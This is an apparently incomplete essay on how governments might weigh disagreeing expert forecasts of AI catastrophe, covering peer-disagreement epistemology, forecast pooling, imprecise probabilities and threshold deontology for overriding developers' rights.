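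News of a disagreement is higher-order evidence, or evidence about how reliable somebody's judgement is. First-order evidence, such as a test result or an incident report, bears on the question directly. The two can conflict. The paper *more hope for conciliationism* mentions people who learn that they have taken a drug that distorts reasoning. Keeping their opinion seems to ignore the drug, but abandoning it seems to ignore first-order evidence that may be strong.

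### The case for equal weight

The philosophical debate is mostly about epistemic peers. In *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, Matheson counts two people as peers about a claim when they are equally well placed to judge it, and so equally likely to be right.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that a peer's opinion deserves the same weight as one's own. Suppose two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch the same finish. One is confident that Horse A won, and the other is just as confident that Horse B did. If the first friend now thinks she is 70% likely to be right, she has gained some evidence that she is the better judge merely by disagreeing. Over a long series of races, without ever seeing the official results, she would become almost certain that her friend had made most of the mistakes. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that each friend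 should think she is 50% likely to be right.

The full version of his view allows for unequal advisers and odd circumstances. Before thinking a question through, people can estimate how likely they would be to be right in a given kind of disagreement. If that disagreement arises, they should be as confident as that estimate. Suppose two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates a share of $28 while the other gets $280. The first can reasonably favour her own answer, because she would have expected an answer that seemed insane to her to be wrong. But if her friend finds $28 equally insane, and each of them has sometimes been right in past disagreements of this sort, she no longer has that reason to favour her own answer. AI sceptics who find a 10% chance of catastrophe ridiculous are probably in the second situation, since many of their opponents find 0.1% ridiculous.

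In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen defends conciliationism, a broader family of views which hold that people should often revise their opinions a good deal when others disagree. Conciliationism's main principle is that people should assess an opponent's credentials without relying on the disputed reasoning. A sceptic would break this rule by arguing that researchers who fear AI will kill everyone must be poor judges of the risk because it will not happen.

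Conciliating doesn't always mean meeting halfway. Christensen imagines reaching 92% confidence in something, after allowing for his own mistakes, and then learning that a peer reached 91%. He should probably go above 92%, because the peer has in effect checked his work. By the same reasoning, two forecasters who independently arrive at a 1% risk might both have reason to go lower.

### Why the original evidence still matters

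In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) thinks the equal weight view is badly wrong to disregard the evidence peers share once they have compared opinions. Suppose one peer gives a hypothesis 80% and another gives it 20%, and their shared evidence in fact supports 20%. Under this view, both should move to 50%, so the peer who read the evidence correctly must move as far as the one who misread it. In another case, the evidence supports 30%, but two peers misjudge it and say 70% and 90%. The equal weight view seems to imply that it is reasonable for them to settle on 80%. Kelly doubts that splitting the difference is enough to make their belief reasonable.

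Kelly also rejects the opposite extreme, the view that people who have read the evidence correctly can ignore everyone else. Suppose a mathematician proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues, who each independently say that it fails. Although the proof is sound, she should still lose confidence, because she can't be certain that she hasn't made a mistake. Kelly therefore holds the *total evidence view*, on which a reasonable belief depends on both the first-order evidence and how peers judge it. When the first-order evidence is strong and there are few peers, it should count for most. As more peers judge the question independently, their opinions can outweigh it.

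Christensen replies that conciliationism describes only how to respond to the disagreement itself, which is one piece of evidence. People who have misread the rest of their evidence still have reason to correct that, so the view doesn't imply that their compromise is rational. This seems a fair answer, and it brings the two positions closer than they first appear. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that some philosophers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who believes it and counts them as peers has to become less confident in it. That is awkward for the general theory, but it does little to show that the friend at the racecourse may stay at 70%.

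Most officials are outsiders to the dispute. Kelly accepts that someone who knows nothing relevant except how opinion divides among equally reliable people should weigh those people equally. A minister who can't assess arguments about AI is close to that position, so the two theories give her almost the same advice. The theories diverge once a government employs people who can examine the arguments. Even Christensen thinks that an outsider who can read the evidence, and sees that it supports 20%, should end up below 50% when one peer says 20% and another says 80%. Good technical advice is therefore useful on either theory. But there is so little first-order evidence about AI catastrophe that officials may still have to rely heavily on the forecasters' opinions.

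### Are superforecasters and AI researchers peers?

The accuracy results from the 2022 tournament give no clear reason to rank either group above the other on extinction. One group may still be more reliable, but nobody knows which, and both may be unreliable.

Elga has a further reason for doubting that people in such disputes are peers. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights, and when doctors may withhold treatment. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. AI sceptics and their opponents likewise disagree about how fast the world can change and how far to trust a long theoretical argument. On Elga's account, each side may be entitled to roughly keep its view, which might help explain why the 2023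 collaboration changed people's views so little.

But only people who already hold views on the surrounding questions have this entitlement. An official without such views needs some outside reason to prefer one group of forecasters, and Elga offers no method for rating advisers. He considers how to rate them a huge question that differs from field to field.

In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) study President Obama's decision in spring 2011 about whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. The leader of the CIA team put the chance that he was there as high as 95%. Most advisers said about 80%, the deputy director of intelligence, Michael Morell, said 60%, and some went as low as 30% or 40%. Obama complained that these estimates left him more confused, and he settled on 50/50.

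Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend asking about each adviser's starting assumptions, information and method. They would discount the lowest estimate because it came from a "red team" told to be sceptical. The highest came from someone who had led the search and might have trusted its results too much. Morell had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraqi weapons and had become wary of circumstantial evidence. An official can ask similar questions about superforecasters' habit of expecting slow change and about AI researchers' reasons for entering their field. Friedman and Zeckhauser also warn that leaders tend to judge advisers on a handful of past successes, as an official would by preferring AI researchers because of one mathematics contest.

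Independence matters as much as individual reliability. Elga accepts that 99 peers who each work out a problem alone should overwhelm one person's answer, but people who have read the same essays and talked to one another have not worked alone. Statisticians have a simple formula for the loss. If the errors of any two of *n* forecasters have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as informative as that of

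n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With 80 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. The true correlation among AI forecasters is unknown, but both camps have shared habits and shared reading. It is probably better to treat them as a few voices than to count heads.

### Pooling 0.4% and 10%

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a formula. Take 0.4%, which is roughly the tournament superforecasters' median for extinction, and 10%, the higher of the two medians in the AI Impacts survey, and suppose for simplicity that they describe the same event. The obvious method is the arithmetic mean:

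(0.4% + 10%) / 2 = 5.2%.

The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 0.4% means odds of 1 to 249. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the combined odds are 1 to √(9 × 249), or about 1 to 47.3. This corresponds to a probability of 1/48.3, or about 2.1%.

The two rules respond differently when a forecaster changes position.

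| Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 10% | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| 0.04% | 10% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| 0% | 10% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 0.4% | 20% | 10.2% | 3.1% |

Lowering the sceptic's estimate from one in 250 to one in 2,500 barely changes the arithmetic mean but reduces the geometric mean a lot. If the sceptic says zero, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other estimates.

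Friedman and Zeckhauser justify the arithmetic mean with two urns. One contains 40% red marbles and the other 80%, and nobody can tell which is which. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of red, because any other answer would treat one urn as more likely than the other. *Average probabilities, not log odds* also favors the arithmetic mean in a case much closer to AI risk, where one expert says 1% and another says 10%. The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one forecaster has the right picture and there is no way to tell which. Suppose two engineers inspect a balcony, and one gives it a 50% chance of collapsing tonight while the other says one in ten billion. A sensible guest would stay off the balcony, even though the geometric mean of the odds is only about one in 100,000.

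The case for averaging odds starts from a different assumption, that each forecast is a considered summary of a lot of evidence. A very low number then carries information, since a forecaster needs better grounds to say one in 2,500 than one in 250, and the arithmetic mean throws most of that away. Averaging odds also handles new evidence neatly. Suppose a test result arrives that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Pooling the odds and then updating gives the same answer as updating each forecast and then pooling. With the arithmetic mean, the first order gives 14.1% and the second 13.1%. (On the urn picture 14.1% is correct, because the result also makes it likelier that the pessimist's urn is the real one.)

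In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared rules for combining forecasts, using 69 geopolitical questions and about 1,300 forecasters. Averaging odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. It also beat them on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, although giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the formula. These questions had answers within a few years, and few of them resembled a one-off catastrophe, so the results are only a weak guide to combining estimates of AI catastrophe.

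Neither average is right when the advisers hold different information. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Somebody who knew both facts should go above 40%, and Bayes' rule gives about 84% if the facts are independent. Some statisticians correct for this by pushing the pooled odds further from even, usually by raising them to a power. With a power of 2.5, the 2.1% above would fall to about one in 15,000. That seems far too large a change to justify as a correction for timid forecasters, especially when nobody knows whether AI forecasters are timid. It would be better for the forecasters to share what they know before anyone pools their answers, as the tournament's teams did.

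The choice of forecasters also matters when only a few are pooled. If a second sceptic joins and repeats the 0.4% estimate without adding any new evidence, the arithmetic mean falls to 3.6% and the geometric mean of the odds to 1.2%.

The arithmetic mean seems somewhat better suited to AI, because the two camps disagree mainly about which picture of the world is right. But most forecasters have already allowed for the chance that the other side is right, so their numbers summarise both possibilities, which favours averaging odds. An official could defend any estimate from about 2% to 5%. The choice of rule matters because a measure worth taking only if the risk exceeds 3% would pass under one rule and fail under the other.

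### Keeping the whole range

Some philosophers and economists would represent the uncertainty by a set of probabilities, called imprecise probabilities, instead of pooling the forecasts into one number. Here the set would run from 0.4% to 10%. Unlike a single number, a range preserves the distinction between having strong evidence for 5% and having almost no idea.

Officials then need a rule for acting on the range. Suppose a precaution causes a loss of 1 unit, a catastrophe causes a loss of 30, and the precaution would certainly prevent the catastrophe. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.12 units at the bottom of the range and 3 at the top.

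The most cautious rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized in 1989, compares the worst expected result of each option. It favors the precaution, since 1 is less than 3. But only the highest forecast counts, so a single alarmist can decide policy by widening the range. The result can also depend on whose fears the official has included. If someone argues that the precaution might itself cause a disaster, for instance by handing the technology to a reckless rival, the comparison must include that worst case too.

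Leonid Hurwicz, another economist, proposed a compromise that gives some weight to the worst case and the rest to the best. Under this rule, the precaution in the example is the better choice if the worst case gets more than about 31% of the weight. But the evidence can't determine that weight, and choosing it amounts to choosing a point in the range, which is what using a range was supposed to avoid.

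Under minimax regret, an official chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning how much worse off she could be than if she had chosen correctly. The worst-case regret is 2 for doing nothing and 0.88 for the precaution, so this rule also favours the precaution. However, adding a third option can change how the rule ranks the first two, even if nobody would choose the third, which is odd in a public justification.

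More permissive rules allow any option that is best at some probability in the range. They permit both options in the example, so they give no guidance when experts disagree. Under Truman Bewley's rule, an official may leave the status quo only for an option that is better at every probability in the range. The precaution fails this test because its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit at a probability of 0.4%. The verdict depends on what counts as the status quo, since the same rule that forbids introducing a halt would keep one that was already in force.

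A more general objection is that cautious use of a range of probabilities can lead someone to refuse a guaranteed gain. Imagine two bets on an AI disaster small enough that the bets could still be paid. The first pays $2 if there is no disaster and loses $20 if there is. The second pays $100 if there is a disaster and loses $1 if there isn't. Someone who judges each bet by its worst expected result over the range refuses both, because the first loses money on average if the chance of disaster is 10%, and the second does if the chance is 0.4%. Together, though, the bets pay $1 if there is no disaster and $80 if there is. A government that judged its policies one at a time in this way could reject a set of policies that would be certain to leave it better off.

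Friedman and Zeckhauser go further and argue that, for choosing between actions, a range always implies a single number. They would treat "between 40% and 80%" as 60% unless some part of the range is more plausible. This may not work for very small probabilities. The midpoint between 0.4% and 10% is 5.2% on the ordinary scale but about 2.1% on the log-odds scale, and the range alone doesn't determine which scale to use. Reporting the range next to a best estimate seems sensible, provided officials explain how they derived the estimate from the range.

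### When a reassuring argument might be wrong

The lowest forecasts have a special weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk *if the argument behind the calculation is sound*. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks excellent, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives one in a million, about a thousand times the report's own figure, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

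Serious flaws are not that rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got the same scrutiny as those in top journals. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the behaviour of lithium-7. One safety analysis for a particle collider used an argument of around 30 steps to put the chance of making a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance that the argument fails somewhere. Another step in the collider's safety case wrongly treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else, and the collider had run for five years before anyone noticed the mistake.

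*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned even smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that small by itself.

For AI this matters most for the superforecasters whose estimates were practically zero. If one of them estimates one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is badly wrong and a 2% risk of extinction in that case, the corrected figure is about one in a thousand. Corrections to the two figures from the pooling example are smaller. If each argument has a 20% chance of failing, and the other camp's number is right when it fails, 0.4% rises to about 2.3% and 10% falls to about 8.1%. Doubt about the arguments brings the two numbers closer together, but it changes the low one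 far more in proportion.

The formula corrects the output of an argument, but a careful forecaster's 0.4% is supposed to be an overall judgement that already allows for mistakes, so applying the formula to it could count the same doubt twice. An official should find out which kind of number she has. Sceptics can also meet the objection by offering several independent reasons for safety, as the collider's defenders did. They argued that any black hole would evaporate, and that even if it didn't, the survival of very dense stars shows it would grow too slowly to matter. A sceptic about AI catastrophe might argue that AI won't seek power, that people would notice in time if it did, and that humanity is hard to wipe out. Together these reasons make a stronger case than any one of them alone, as long as the same mistake wouldn't undermine all three.

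This reasoning doesn't justify banning just anything. Ord and colleagues consider the fear that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. Without a known mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. AI differs because people have described mechanisms by which it could cause a catastrophe, though some of them have also described ways in which a halt could make things worse.

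### A best estimate and the confidence behind it

Confidence in a probability is much like the weight of evidence behind it. Friedman and Zeckhauser's later paper, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, defines confidence as how sound analysts believe the basis for their estimate is.

Confidence in an estimate can be divided into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness, which is how much further study would be likely to change the estimate. In a survey experiment, 223 national security officials at the US National War College considered imaginary decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. The researchers varied the probability and each kind of confidence, and all three kinds influenced the officials' judgements. Imaginary decisions are very different from real ones, but the result suggests that decision-makers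 can distinguish these ideas.

For AI, the disagreement leaves the best estimate at around 2% to 5%, which is 5 to 13 times the lower forecast. Even an official who thought the sceptics nine times as credible as the researchers would get about 1.4% from a weighted average. But the disagreement is also a reason for her to have low confidence in whatever figure she adopts. In Keynes's terms, the weight of evidence is small. Learning about the disagreement can reveal that there was less good evidence behind the estimate than people had assumed, though it can't reduce the weight itself, since for Keynes new evidence always adds to it.

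Scholars disagree about whether low confidence in a probability should affect a decision. Most decision theorists hold that a 5% chance should count the same however weak the evidence behind it. They consider the common preference for known odds a mistake. People with this preference would rather bet on an urn known to be half red and half black than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins, as if red and black could both be less than 50% likely in the unknown urn. In their 2014 article, Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this view and say that confidence matters for a decision mainly through responsiveness. The later paper adds that many people have an ethical objection to a government harming someone without solid evidence, even when the probabilities favour it, which is why they object to police stops based on group statistics. This seems right where rights are at stake, because people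 who are certain to bear a burden can fairly ask for more than an estimate in which the forecasters themselves have little confidence.

In 2007, intelligence analysts told President Bush they were virtually certain that a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme, but they reported low confidence because they could not find the rest of the programme. Bush declined to bomb the reactor, on the ground that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat. It was also years from producing material for a weapon, so waiting carried little risk. Israel destroyed it later that year. Waiting was riskier in the case of bin Laden. Obama asked for more intelligence in the autumn of 2010, but by the spring the agencies had run out of ways to get it, and each extra week gave the people in the compound more time to leave. He ordered the raid although his analysts gave a lower probability,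 and disagreed more, than Bush's had about al-Kibar.

### Is disagreement a reason to do nothing?

Suspending judgement about whether a catastrophe will happen doesn't mean giving it a probability of zero. People insure their houses without believing that they will burn down. So expert disagreement doesn't by itself show that the government should leave things alone, even if disagreement requires people to suspend judgement and nobody should act on a belief they have suspended.

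Expert disagreement can raise a decision-maker's estimate of the risk as well as lower it. An official who started at 30% should become less worried on hearing from the superforecasters, and one who started at 0.1% should become more worried on hearing from the researchers. Under a rule that disagreement means inaction, the second official would become less willing to act after hearing news that should worry them more.

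*Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on risk assessment, observes that the engineers who warned NASA against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to support them either. When officials must choose and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to work with contested probabilities, because doing nothing relies on them too. The comparison with AI is limited, because postponing a launch takes away nobody's rights. The engineers also had evidence of a specific fault, whereas AI forecasters disagree about what the fault would be.

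Requiring agreement would also give every dissenter a veto. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would need to find only one respectable forecaster with a low estimate, and it could pay for the search. Acting on the highest available forecast has a similar problem, because campaigners for regulation can look for a forecaster with a high estimate.

A better argument for inaction is that the government should wait for more evidence, but this depends on whether better evidence is coming and how much harm the delay could do. The 2023 collaboration suggests that evidence available by 2030 would only slightly narrow the disagreement about catastrophe. But superforecasters changed their minds quickly about how much AI will affect society, so some estimates may respond more to new evidence than that project implies. A government that decides to wait should name the evidence it is waiting for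 and explain how that evidence would change its decision. It should also expect people who fear an early catastrophe to disagree with it about how long it can safely wait.

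## How probable must a catastrophe be before a right may be overridden?

An official who has settled on an estimate of the risk must still decide whether it is high enough to act on. That depends on how much the proposed measure would reduce the risk and how serious a wrong it would involve. It also depends on whether a danger can ever justify overriding a right, which philosophers dispute.

### Rights that hold up to a point

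Consequentialists hold that an act is permissible if no alternative would have a better outcome. Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best outcome, and absolutists among them make no exception even to prevent a disaster. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*. Anyone who held that AI developers' rights were absolute would have to mean this literally, though most people who repeat it are probably exaggerating.

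In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treated rights as constraints that people may not breach even to prevent more breaches by others. In a footnote, he asked whether people may breach them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", but wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Huemer thinks the footnote comes close to taking back Nozick's absolutism. Bernard Williams thought that such horrors lie beyond morality and that people who face them simply act. His view is little help to a government, because a government has to decide in advance and give its reasons.

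The legal philosopher Michael Moore gave a more definite answer in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), after an Israeli commission largely defended how the country's security service had interrogated terrorist suspects. He called himself a threshold deontologist. As Alexander (2000) explains in *Deontology at the Threshold*, Moore held that nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that torture becomes permissible, and perhaps a duty, once enough lives are at stake. Moore set this threshold so high that he thought almost no decision a real interrogator faces would reach it.

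Some threshold deontologists set the same threshold of harm for overriding every right. Others raise the threshold with the seriousness of the wrong, so stepping on a snail needs much less justification than stepping on a baby. This sliding scale seems better for AI policy, since stopping a training run is a far smaller wrong than torture.

Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If saving a thousand lives can justify torturing an innocent person, it is hard to see why saving nine hundred can't, or why two thousand aren't required. He also points out that a threshold can have an odd result. If the threshold is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger, a rescuer could drag one more person into danger and would then have permission to kill an innocent person to save all thousand.

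Moore replied in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) that the more stringent obligation always wins. The obligation not to torture is more stringent below the threshold, and the obligation to prevent the deaths is more stringent above it. This explains why a threshold exists but not where it lies. It also brings the view close to consequentialism, because a sliding scale gives the same verdicts as a theory that counts the agent's own wrongdoing as an especially bad outcome.

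A government might not mind that, since it needs verdicts more than labels. The lack of a set threshold is a bigger problem. Two officials who agree about everything to do with AI could still disagree about the threshold, with one setting it at 100,000 lives and the other at ten million. Those thresholds differ by a factor of 100, whereas the forecasts of 0.4% and 10% differ by only a factor of 25.

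### From a number of lives to a probability

Threshold deontologists usually write as if the disaster were certain. To apply their view to a forecast, let R be the harm that would justify overriding the right if the measure were certain to prevent it. Let L be the loss in the catastrophe, p its probability if the government does nothing, and e the share of that risk the measure removes. The measure then lowers the probability of catastrophe by p × e, and on average it prevents a loss of p × e × L. If an uncertain benefit counts in proportion to its probability, the government may override the right when

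p × e × L ≥ R.

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the probability threshold:

p* = R / (e × L).

Suppose a government would have to be sure of saving a million lives before it overrode the rights in question. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, and the measure would remove 1% of the risk. Then

p* = 1,000,000 / (0.01 × 8,000,000,000) = 1.25%.

The lower forecast of 0.4% is below the threshold, because at that probability the measure saves only 320,000 lives on average. The higher forecast of 10% is well above it, with an average of eight million lives saved. Pooling the two forecasts also gives a probability above the threshold, whether we use the geometric mean of the odds (2.1%) or the arithmetic mean (5.2%).

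A million lives is a high threshold for restricting research, given that in philosophers' examples, saving a thousand lives is often enough to justify torture. But R has to cover everyone the measure burdens, including any patients who would die waiting for medicines that a halt delayed. If R were 100 million, p* would be 125%, and no forecast could justify the measure. Even if extinction were certain, removing 1% of the risk would save only 80 million lives on average.

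The loss also has to match the event whose probability forecasters estimated. In the forecasting studies, a global catastrophe is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. If it killed exactly that many, L would be 800 million and the threshold would rise to 12.5%. An official who multiplied the forecast probability of a global catastrophe by eight billion would exaggerate the case for acting.

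### Effectiveness can matter more than the forecast

The share of the risk that a measure removes affects the result as much as the probability does. With R at one million and L at eight billion, the formula gives these results:

| Share of risk removed (e) | Threshold (p*) | 0.4% | 2.1% | 5.2% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.5% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
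| 1% | 1.25% | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 5% | 0.25% | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The disagreement between the sceptics and the worried forecasters affects the decision only if the measure would remove between 0.125% and 3.125% of the risk. Above that range, the measure passes on both forecasts, and below it, the measure fails on both. An official might therefore learn more by studying how well a proposed measure would work than by commissioning another survey about extinction.

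Forecasters may disagree about how much a rule would reduce the risk of catastrophe as well as about the risk itself, so the forecaster who is less worried about AI can have the better reason to support the rule. A pessimist might put the risk at 10% but think advanced AI will be so hard to control that the rule would remove only 0.1% of that risk. The rule would then save 800,000 lives on average and fail the test. A sceptic might put the risk at 0.4% and attribute most of it to a few careless companies, which the rule could restrain. If the rule removed 5% of that risk, it would save 1.6 million lives on average and pass.

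Some measures could increase the risk, for instance by handing the lead in AI to a more reckless developer. In that case e is negative, so no probability of catastrophe would justify the measure, and a higher forecast would count against it.

### May deontologists multiply?

In the worked case, a measure that just meets the threshold has a one-in-8,000 chance of saving humanity. Under the formula, this is equivalent to saving a million people for certain. Consequentialists usually accept this kind of arithmetic, but many deontologists distrust it, and the threshold comes from deontology.

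Huemer argues that if an act certain to have some feature gives a person a reason of weight W, then a probability p that it has the feature gives a reason of weight p × W. Under this rule, a right can have enormous weight, as long as the weight is finite. He arrives at the rule partly because absolutists have trouble dealing with risk. Take Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong knowingly to punish an innocent person. If any chance of innocence rules out punishment, courts can never convict. If only certainty of innocence rules it out, the prohibition almost never applies. The remaining option is a cut-off, such as a 10% chance of innocence, above which punishment is wrong whatever good it would do.

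Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, tested cut-offs of this kind with a case about two skiers. The skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A bystander with a rifle can stop either avalanche only by shooting the skier who would set it off. On the theory in question, she ought to shoot a skier who means to kill but may never shoot one who is unaware of the danger. She can't tell whether either skier means to kill.

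Suppose the cut-off is 10% and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The bystander may shoot the first skier, and she may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so she may not shoot both. Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem, because two permissible acts add up to a forbidden one. If she judged each shot separately, she could shoot both skiers with two bullets but not with a single bullet that would hit them both, and surely the number of bullets can't make that difference.

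Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the cut-off should apply to each possible victim separately. They argued that constraints exist because of what individuals can object to, and neither skier faces more than an 8% risk of wrongful death. On their view, the bystander may therefore shoot both, whether with one bullet or two.

Huemer argues against a per-person cut-off with the example of a soldier in a just war who has three ways to end it, each of which would save many more people than it killed. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, where there is a 10% chance that all of them are non-combatants and a 90% chance that none are. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. A cut-off of 10% per person forbids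 only the first option, since nobody in the building or the cities faces more than a 10% risk of being wrongly killed. A soldier who had to choose between shooting the brother and destroying a city would therefore have to destroy the city. The original problem also returns whenever several risky acts threaten the same person.

### Lazar's case for multiplying, and two objections

*In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) argues that deontologists would do better to assess killing in war by adapting decision theory, in which people weigh each possible outcome by its probability. A deontologist might instead want people to be sure beyond reasonable doubt before they kill, as juries must be before they convict, but Lazar argues that this test faces insurmountable obstacles.

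The usual defence of weighing outcomes this way is that it produces good results over many decisions. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, gives up that defence because deontologists don't think good long-run results justify an act. It would also be a weak defence here, since extinction would leave no later decisions to make up for the loss.

One of his own arguments is that what a probability cut-off excludes depends on how people describe the possibilities. Suppose a firefighter planning a controlled burn may ignore anything with a probability below 1%. She could divide "the weather turns dangerous" into many specific combinations of wind and temperature until each one falls below 1%, and then ignore them all.

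Lazar also argues that any verdict reached by adjusting probabilities could be reached by adjusting the weights of the reasons instead. He thinks a soldier who kills an innocent person does a greater wrong the more likely it was, when the soldier fired, that the victim was innocent, because taking the bigger risk shows less respect. On his view, this disrespect should increase the weight of the wrong and leave the probability unchanged.

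This argument shows that multiplying is flexible more than that it is correct, but it suggests a way to account for weak evidence in the formula. If overriding people's rights based on a few informed guesses shows them less respect than doing so based on solid evidence, R should be larger when the evidence is poor. Doubling R in the worked case would raise the threshold to 2.5%. The arithmetic mean of the two forecasts would still exceed it, but the geometric mean of the odds would not.

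Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects altogether the idea of multiplying a harm's moral weight by its probability. He imagines a driver taking food to a town with a famine, who can save time by crossing farmland where children sometimes run about out of his sight. The drive becomes harder to justify as the chance of hitting a child rises, and easier as the food becomes more likely to arrive too late by road. Tenenbaum accepts this, but he thinks it shows only that probability matters, not that doubling the probability doubles the reason. Multiplying makes sense for someone trying to produce as much value as possible, but deontologists don't think that is the aim of morality. In his view, moral rules apply to kinds of acts, and risking a child's life is a different kind of act from taking it.

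A deontologist who agreed with Tenenbaum could accept that 10% makes a stronger case for a halt than 0.4% does, and still deny that any formula gives the threshold. This seems reasonable, but it leaves an official with little to say to someone who thinks the threshold is ten times higher or lower.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, offers a non-arbitrary cut-off of 50%. In his example, a man has tickets to a big game but can't remember whether he promised to spend the afternoon helping a friend paint her house. If keeping a promise matters infinitely more than any game, and the probability that he promised is at least 50%, then painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. He should therefore paint, however much he would enjoy the game. Below 50%, this argument no longer settles the question.

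None of the median forecasts of an AI catastrophe is close to 50%. But Tarsney's argument relies on a safe option, since nobody is wronged if the man paints a house without having promised to. A government has no such option, because a halt certainly burdens developers and inaction may leave everyone else in danger. Tarsney also thinks giving constraints finite weights, as Lazar does, abandons most of what was distinctive about deontology. Threshold deontologists have already given up much of that by allowing that enough lives can outweigh a right.

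### When the doubt is about the harm

These philosophers mostly discuss uncertainty about whether an act violates a right. The bystander knows that the avalanches are coming but is unsure whether the skiers are guilty. A government planning to halt AI development is instead unsure whether there is a catastrophe to prevent, though it knows that it will act against developers' rights.

Cut-offs cause trouble here too, because the result can depend on how officials divide up the dangers. Suppose a law allowed a halt only against dangers with a probability of at least 1%. Officials who opposed a halt could list an engineered virus, a loss of control and an accidental war as separate dangers, each with a probability of 0.5%. None would meet the threshold, although the chance of at least one occurring would be about 1.5% if they were independent.

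In an example from Huemer that is closer to the AI case, the cut-off applies to a benefit. Some people think a great work of art is worth more than any amount of poverty relief. Suppose they fund artists only when the chance of a masterpiece is above some cut-off, and two struggling painters each fall just below it. Funding either one would be a mistake, but funding both would be right, because the chance that at least one succeeds is above the cut-off.

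Multiplying avoids this result only if R grows with the rights at stake, because a government that adds up the lives saved by several measures must, in fairness, also add up the wrongs. If R were fixed at a million lives for every measure or package of measures, a government could justify two rules that save 600,000 lives each by combining them, although neither would meet the threshold alone.

The argument for a criminal standard of proof applies less well to a halt on development. That standard exists largely to keep innocent people from being punished as if they were guilty, but a halt doesn't accuse anyone, and it burdens a developer equally whether or not the danger is real. Developers can still object that they are sure to bear a loss for a benefit that may not exist. That objection is relevant to who should have to prove what, even if developers have no claim to be treated like defendants.

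Focusing on individuals, as Aboodi, Borer and Enoch recommend, raises a different difficulty. At the threshold in the worked case, the measure lowers each person's risk of dying by only one in 8,000. No single person could demand much from a developer for that, so the case for the measure depends on adding up eight billion small claims. Many deontologists dislike adding up claims this way and deny, for example, that preventing any number of headaches could justify letting someone die. But if the measure does prevent extinction, everyone it saves keeps a whole life. The claims are small if judged by people's prospects beforehand and very large if judged by what finally happens to them, and deontologists disagree about which to use.

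Lazar leaves two other questions open. One is whether to give more weight to outcomes whose probabilities are known fairly precisely. Many people would, which in the case of AI favours the developers, because their loss is certain while the catastrophe's probability is disputed. The other is whether people should be more averse to risk when the worst case is really bad. Lazar suspects they should, which favours precautions unless the precaution also has a terrible worst case.

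### A threshold that falls as the stakes rise

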